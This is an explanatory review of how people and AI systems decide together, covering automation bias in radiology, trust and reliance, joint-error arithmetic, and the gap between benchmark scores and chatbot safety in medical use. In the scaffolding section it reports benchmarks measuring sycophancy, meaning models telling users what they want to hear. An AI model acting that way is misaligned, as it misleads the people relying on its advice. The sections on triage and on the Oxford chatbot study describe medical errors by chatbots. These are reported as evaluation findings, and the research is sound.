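# Safety of Decisions Made by People and AI Systems Together

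## What makes a decision shared between a person and an AI system safe or unsafe?

Many AI systems affect people mainly through what somebody does with their output. A hospital's AI system marks a scan as suspicious, and a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A coding assistant writes a command, and a developer decides whether to run it. The people and AI systems involved in such a decision form a *joint system*. Its safety depends on the quality of the AI, how often people notice when the AI is wrong, how often they overrule it when it is right, and how much harm follows in each case. Engineers and psychologists studied these questions in cockpits and process plants decades before doctors could consult AI.

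### One scan and the ways it can go wrong

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, grades how suspicious it looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Suppose an AI system shows its own suggested grade beside the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues put 27 radiologists in roughly this position with 50 mammograms. The AI was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

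*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports mammogram results by reader experience. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Few hospitals would buy a system that errs on 30% of cases, as this one did, so these figures do not estimate how often AI misleads radiologists at work. They also compare right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. Even so, it is hard to attribute all of such a large drop among very experienced readers to that help.

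When a radiologist and an AI system make a decision together, the system can miss a tumour or mark healthy tissue, the radiologist can accept a wrong grade or reject a right one, or something can go wrong afterwards. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on an eye-tracking study, gives some evidence of how radiologists come to accept a wrong grade. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader finds) fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the cancer cases less often and for less time.

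The safety of a shared decision depends partly on what happens afterward, because later checks catch some errors but not others. Laboratory results reveal that a biopsy was needless, but a missed cancer may grow until the next screening. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recalls how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. One independent position fix during that time might have prevented the grounding.

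Researchers largely agree on the terms for the middle step. *Reliance* is whether a person follows, adapts or sets aside an AI output. It is *appropriate* when the person follows output that is right and sets aside output that is wrong. *Overreliance* means following output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means setting aside output that is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, which fits what the eye-tracking study found. The safeguard against it is *verification*, which means checking an output against evidence that does not depend on the system that produced it. The image on the radiologist's screen provides that evidence if she examines it.

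### Trust, reliance and the older study of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where machinery did the routine work and a human operator stood by. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually including the job of watching the machine. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to that job. Nobody can effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Operators who no longer run the process lose the skill to take it over, and a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to control. More fundamentally, management installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it has decided well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded.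 This conclusion applies less to a radiologist, who has time and an image to study, than to an operator who must check a fast controller as it runs.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people use automation badly. *Misuse* is relying on it too much. *Disuse* is neglecting it, and they traced much of this to false alarms. Designers make false alarms more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose one patient in 200 has a disease, and a detector catches every such patient but also fires on 5% of healthy ones. It will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and staff will learn to ignore it. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result.

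Lee and See turned from behaviour to the attitude behind it. *Trust* here means a person's belief that an AI system will perform well in a given situation. Lee and See prefer to call it an attitude based on such beliefs, but they agree that it comes before relying on the system. They argue that trust should match capability, and they call trust that is too high overtrust and trust that is too low distrust. Beyond matching on average, trust should rise and fall noticeably as capability does, which they call resolution, and attach to particular functions and moments, which they call specificity. A radiologist with specific trust might rely on a system for one type of lesion and doubt it for another where its record is poor.

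Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. A questionnaire can measure trust in a few minutes, but that is not enough to establish whether people will rely on a system. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it. They also point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice.

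Relying on an AI can be sensible even when trust in it is low. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites the argument that a person may do well to hand a task to an AI that performs it worse, if this frees their attention for something more important. The report also notes conflicting evidence on whether matching trust to an AI's reliability improves results. If the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the AI helps little because the person has no better answer.

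People's feelings about a decision can similarly fail to match its quality. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with 16 clinicians, participants rated their trust in the system at an average of 5.18 out of 7. They were significantly more confident in their diagnoses when they used it, but not significantly more accurate. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but a hospital that had asked only about trust and confidence would have considered the trial a success.

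### The arithmetic of joint error

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that recent studies cast doubt on the usual hope that a person and an AI system working together will catch each other's errors.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which it is right. Let *o* be the chance that the person ends up wrong when the AI is wrong, and *u* the chance that the person ends up wrong when the AI is right. Every case falls on one side or the other, so

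joint error = (1 − *a*)·*o* + *a*·*u*

The AI alone has an error rate of 1 − *a*. The person improves on it only if the joint error is smaller than that, and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *a*·*u*

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects an AI error. The right side is the share in which the person changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one.

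If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, the person spoils 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of all cases. The AI errs in 10% of cases, so the person must correct more than 45% of its errors to improve on the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99% and the person still spoils 5% of its right answers, the spoiled answers make up 4.95% of all cases, while the AI's errors make up only 1%. Even correcting every error would not make up for the spoiled answers, so the person can help only by spoiling fewer than about 1% of the AI's right answers.

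People should not necessarily withdraw as AI improves, because *o* and *u* change with the circumstances. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Their *u* then falls and their *o* rises. If a person approves everything, *u* is 0 and *o* is 1, and the joint system makes the same decisions as the AI alone but costs more. This possibility matters for permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an AI agent's action before it goes ahead.

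Most people also want the partnership to do better than the person alone, not just better than the AI alone. Meta-analyses of human-AI experiments usually distinguish *augmentation*, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, in which the person with AI does better than either the person alone or the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that synergy requires the joint system to meet two conditions. The AI errors it corrects must outnumber the right AI answers it spoils, which is the break-even condition above, and the same must hold for the errors and right answers the person would have given alone.

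They applied the result to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's advice, then decided. The counts below come from two of the studies, one of knee MRI scans and one of video clips of colorectal lesions.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
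| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

In the knee study, the AI was wrong 306 times, and the radiologists corrected 203 of those errors (66%). When the AI was right, they still reached the wrong decision in 249 of 1,242 cases (20%). Together they reached 77% accuracy, compared with 76% for the radiologists alone and 80% for the AI alone, which is slight augmentation but not synergy. The endoscopists corrected only 1,199 of their AI's 2,865 errors (42%), but when it was right, they reached the wrong decision in only 424 of 7,715 cases (about 5.5%). With the AI they reached 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. An evaluation that measured only overreliance would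 have ranked the radiologists above the endoscopists, even though only the endoscopists outperformed their AI.

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven studies. For the other four, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, they propose a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Their counts seem to fit underreliance on the AI better. In each of the four, clinicians who started out wrong and then received right advice mostly kept their wrong answer. They kept it 238 times and changed it 46 times in the knee study, and kept it 649 times and changed it 376 times in one of the endoscopy studies. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice far less often. Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice may have encouraged underreliance, since it gave them a position to defend. The AI in all four studies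 was simulated, so clinicians might respond differently to a deployed product.

The quantity *o* also depends on what counts as overreliance. Of the 103 knee decisions that ended wrong when the AI was wrong, 82 had started wrong. In the other 21, the AI led the radiologist from a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers disagree about whether all 103 should count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that count every acceptance of wrong advice and ten that count only cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. The broad count is the right one for working out how many patients receive a wrong diagnosis, but the narrow one is better for judging how the AI affected the radiologist.

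The errors people introduce by overriding an AI system can also almost exactly offset the errors they correct. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right 66.7% of the time. Participants overrode 35.1% of its wrong recommendations and followed 81.6% of its right ones. They therefore corrected the AI in 11.7% of all cases and introduced an error in 12.3%, so joint accuracy was 66.1%, slightly below the AI's own.

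### When some errors matter more than others

The analysis so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. In the earlier example, the AI is right 99% of the time and the reader wrongly changes 5% of its right answers. Suppose the reader also catches 60% of the AI's errors. Over 10,000 scans, the AI alone makes 100 errors. With the reader, 40 of those remain and 495 new ones appear, so the joint system makes more than five times as many. But suppose all of the AI's errors are missed cancers, all of the reader's are needless recalls for another test, and a missed cancer does 20 times the harm of a recall. Counting a recall as one unit of harm, the AI alone does 2,000 units and the joint system does 800 + 495 = 1,295. The reader therefore reduces total harm, and would do so whenever a missed cancer does more than 8.25 times the harm of a recall, which is the ratio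 of the 495 errors the reader adds to the 60 the reader corrects.

A person can also reduce the number of errors while increasing the total harm. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same reader rescues 600 decisions in 10,000 and spoils 450, leaving 150 fewer errors. But if the spoiled answers are mostly cancers that the AI found and the reader dismissed, and each does twice the harm of an AI error, total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,300. In general, the person helps when the number of rescues times the average harm each prevents is greater than the number of spoiled answers times the average harm each causes. People will disagree about how to weigh these harms, and error rates cannot settle that disagreement.

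*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) proposes training an AI with an objective that penalizes both mistakes and human effort. In its model, the user accepts the AI's recommendation on some cases and solves the rest unaided, so the AI's accuracy matters only on the cases where the user accepts its recommendation. A system that is more accurate on those cases but less accurate on the others can therefore be more useful than one with higher overall accuracy, and a hospital that compared the two on overall accuracy alone could choose the less useful system.

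## Why does a model's test score not tell us how safe it is in use?

The break-even condition used the AI's accuracy as a known number. Developers usually measure that accuracy by giving the model, on its own, complete questions in fixed wording and comparing its answers with a key. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to mention, read a reply several paragraphs long and work out what to do. What the person types affects how good the advice is, so accuracy in use can differ from accuracy on the test. By OpenAI's count, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

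### How 95% became 34%

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study, led from Oxford, that measured the difference. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

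Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the AI users, so if AI users succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded a little under half the time. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Using the chatbots therefore left people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong, but had no clear effect on where they decided to go for care.

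Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the right answers were lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

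Part of the loss happened because users left out relevant details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency line.

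Two participants were given a scenario describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Mahdi, one of the researchers, says nobody knows why such subtle changes in wording altered the response so much. The transcripts suggest at least a partial explanation. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache started.

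The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In roughly half or more of those conversations, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the model's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a piece of information and later used it to test what the model had suggested.

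The 95% figure probably overstates the models' accuracy a little. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a long list had more chances to be correct than the one or two conditions that most participants gave. But this does not easily explain why AI users did worse than the control group, because the researchers scored both groups by the same rule.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. On several topics, a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

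The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results on a scenario did not predict how well real people would name conditions for it, and only weakly predicted how well real people would choose a course of action. The simulated patients' choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

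### Exam questions turned into conversations

Medicine may be an especially hard case, since patients often cannot recognise a right answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied questions that people have a better chance of checking. It used 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers widely use to compare models. Participants answered some questions unaided and others after chatting with GPT-4o or with Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model. Some had to attempt each question themselves before chatting, while others could go straight to the AI. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer. The main study had 650 participants, and together with two earlier pilots it produced 7,336 conversations.

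Leaderboards often require a model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in prose, as a chatbot would, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the difference therefore came from the single-letter format rather than from how people used the model.

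The remaining difference depended on the model. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Accuracy did not drop further when people used Llama. Their questions were still less clear than those in the exam, but they also caught some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

Anyone who chooses between models by test score may overestimate how much better one will be in use. GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when both worked alone, but people using GPT-4o outscored people using Llama by 9 points if they went straight to the AI, and by 5 if they first tried the question themselves.

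Scores for single questions were not much more informative. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two accuracies differed only through sampling. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63, so knowing how the person and the model each perform alone is not enough to predict how they will perform together. Chang and colleagues did improve a simulated user considerably by training it on real conversations, so simulated patients may not always fail as they did in the Oxford study.

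### The software around the model

Developers usually place a model inside other software before anyone uses it. One kind of software is a *scaffold*, which organises the model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts, sending them to separate model calls and combining the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, giving 60,112 scored answers.

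Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each, which was within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate model calls work on them and merges their answers. The score probably dropped because splitting the question usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the intermediate calls answered an open question and a final call had to turn their prose into a choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave each of these calls the whole question, and the scores barely changed.

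The effects behind these averages differed widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer who knew only the average effect would have badly misjudged both. This result is good evidence for Gringras's conclusion that developers need to test each combination of model and scaffold. Gringras built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and calls for an independent replication. The overall drop under map-reduce remained when Gringras left Opus out of the analysis.

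Question format affected scores more than most of the scaffolds did. Removing the answer options from otherwise identical questions raised the measured score by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy, while accuracy on MMLU, included for comparison, fell by 9.2. These differences combine a change in the models' answers with a change in grading, because a program can read a letter directly but Gringras needed another LLM to judge the open answers. They therefore don't show that models are up to 20 points safer in open conversation, but they do show that a published safety score can change substantially when the model has not.

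A model's accuracy can also depend on how people reach it. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection that lets programs send questions to a model, while the public mostly uses a website or app. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about bias and safety from two benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website and the API. They asked each question three times, with web search on and off. Without search, the model was less accurate through the website than through the API, by 2.8 points on one benchmark and 2.6 on the other. Turning search on lowered accuracy through both routes, by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark the website became more accurate than the API.

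The differences in accuracy between the website and the API are small, and some could be due to chance. The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying. In one condition, 21% of questions received different answers across three identical attempts. Most of this inconsistency comes from randomness in the model rather than from the route used to reach it. On the bias questions without search, two answers from the website disagreed 10% of the time, while a website answer and an API answer disagreed 13% of the time. The sources differed much more, with only about 4% of the web pages cited for the same question appearing through both routes. A test of the API therefore gives little indication of what website users will find if they check an answer by following its links.

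### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that gives health guidance, including how urgently to see a doctor. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The prompt required the system to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Doctors call advice that is less urgent than the case requires *under-triage*.

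An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the method was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics reports that the company argued it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

The 52% also comes from only 64 responses to four written cases, which covered two illnesses, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In an additional test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the system under-triaged the patient in none of its 128 responses.

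Another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results is harder to attribute to the answer format they required. A patient reported having thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal test results. The required format was the same in both cases.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered for triage. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six other models in four formats. The first used the original prompts, which told the model to pick a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The second removed these instructions. The third presented the cases in a patient's own words, and the fourth used the same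 rewritten cases but required a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| original, instructions removed | prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| patient's own words | prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| patient's own words | letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but measured under-triage of the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. In the prose answers to the rewritten cases, every recorded miss was advice to see a doctor the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The LLM judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often graded this advice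 as "within 24–48 hours". Of all the prose answers to the rewritten cases, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient would have to check or report.

Requiring models to answer with a letter can also make them look less safe. In a separate experiment with one asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to give a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued from such results, in an earlier version of the paper, that natural conversation removes the apparent failures, but they dropped that general claim after testing the original 60 cases.

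Their results are good evidence against treating 52% as the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies. They are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT Health is safe, since the researchers did not test it. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so some may really have given less urgent advice in prose, regardless of how the judges rated it. On the basic version of the four emergency cases, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in one.

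Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would fare no better, because people leave out symptoms that the written cases supplied. The Oxford conversations support the claim that people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask for whatever is missing. Whether that helps depends on how well it asks. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They ran three models on four scripted patients who opened with vague messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

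Most of these models also asked questions. But in the vomiting case, where the patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin, none asked at the start about long-term illness or regular medication. A short instruction to ask before advising stopped the early advice in all 12 conversations, but only one of the three models then asked about illness or medication in its first reply. The study was small, with one run per case and invented patients, and the models usually corrected a dangerous plan once the patient stated it. Even so, it weakens OpenAI's defence. A single-message test does leave out the conversation, but the decisive fact may not come up there either.

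### Would newer models close the gap?

The main objection to the Oxford study is that its models are old and its tasks artificial. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have released far stronger models since. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well it performs in use would grow.

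More medical knowledge could do little to improve how well the models identify conditions, since they already named a relevant one in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. Most of the improvement there would have to come from models asking better questions and presenting fewer, clearer suggestions. Knowledge could help more with choosing a course of action, where the models alone were right only 56% of the time. The *ChatBench* results suggest that users receive only part of such gains. In that comparison of two models, they received between a fifth and about a third. A model trained to interview patients could still help users more than its exam score suggests.

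The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. A patient has a stronger reason to read carefully than a participant paid £2.25, and can answer questions about how the pain feels. But participants left out some relevant facts even with all of them in front of them, and a patient must first notice which facts matter. Patients may also be frightened, or too unwell to read a long reply to the end. The scenarios covered common conditions, so results for rarer ones could differ.

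Studies of newer systems often don't measure how safe they are in use. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases rather than with patients. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks as they used LLMs around real medical visits. The study helps show how people use chatbots, but it is too small to estimate how often chatbots mislead them.

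*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers far more people, with 116,890 encounters on a public symptom-checking website in 2025. Users could choose between a structured questionnaire and an LLM chat, so differences between the two groups may reflect who picked each tool. The records also contain what users said they intended to do rather than what they did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider literature, finds that research on symptom chatbots also relies on stated intentions.

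Studies of older tools do not supply the missing evidence either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of systems that follow fixed rules. In a commentary on the Oxford and ChatGPT Health studies, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects LLMs to keep improving but considers performance in real triage the decisive test. Ranji thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there.

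## Do people and AI decide better together than the better of the two alone?

A hospital with an AI system that reads scans could let the system decide alone, leave the decision to a radiologist, or show the radiologist the system's advice. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that on average people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone (no synergy).

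### Two meta-analyses, one pattern

Both meta-analyses report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average performer in the better group beats about 69% of the other group.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Few of the systems were generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which overlapped with the earlier set.

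| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |
| Person with AI compared with person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

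The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for synergy overlap, so the figures do not show that generative AI made the loss worse. Without eight experiments that had unusual results, the later figure is −0.20.

The synergy figure in *AutoAnalysis* is based on fewer than 9% of its effect sizes, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did alone. The 54 experiments that did measure this may be unusual. For example, researchers may be more likely to test a chatbot alone when they expect it to do well, which would push the average towards a loss. Both meta-analyses are also slightly biased against the pair, because they compare it with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in each experiment, and part of that lead may have been luck. This matters most when the two are about equally good, and it cannot easily explain losses where the AI was far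 ahead.

The estimated gains over people working alone may be too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

One weakness of *AutoAnalysis* is that AI agents did most of the work. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, assessed the 2,403 that passed and extracted the numbers from the 420 they kept. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. An auditing agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions on which papers to include. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers. Even if the auditor missed nothing in that sample, as many as one in ten of all the papers could contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues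 also acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the overall pattern because it agrees with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand.

Neither average is much use for predicting results in a particular hospital or office. In both meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation among effect sizes came from something other than sampling error, such as differences in the tasks, the people and the AI systems. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) counted synergy in 30% of the cases in the 2024 meta-analysis.

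### When the pair beats both of its members

The clearest difference in the 2024 results was that the pair outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

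Experiments on two tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. They rejected more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted every suggestion. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, well above either alone.

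These experiments fit the explanation, but they don't rule out others. A picture of a bird shows the features needed to identify it, while the wording of a hotel review may offer little to check the AI's suggestion against. People may have done better with the birds because they could see when the AI was wrong. The visible features would then also explain why people were more accurate at that task when working alone.

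The effect of task type is similarly hard to isolate. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). The pair did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = +0.19), although with only 34 effect sizes this gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. But in *AutoAnalysis*, the AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and performed about as well as they did on creation tasks. A difference between decision and creation tasks could therefore be due to the relative ability of people and AI instead of the type of task, and we can't separate these explanations by comparing one feature at a time.

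Vaccaro and colleagues argue that synergy requires the person to be better at some parts of a task, the AI to be better at others, and each part to go to whichever does it better. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI instead each make the whole decision, and then the person chooses between the two answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide almost no evidence of either a benefit or a harm.

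*AutoAnalysis* provides more support for dividing the work between people and AI, which was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. With ten independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The results for explanations also suggest some caution, since explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with greater augmentation in 2026. Researchers may also divide the work mainly on tasks where they already know each side has strengths. To find out whether the division itself helps, they would have to randomly assign people to do the same task with or without it.

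Synergy can occur without such a division. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock using a conventional optimisation program. Those who also used an LLM scored about 10% higher than the better of people without the LLM and the LLM without people. A person made the final decision in this study, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, where people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

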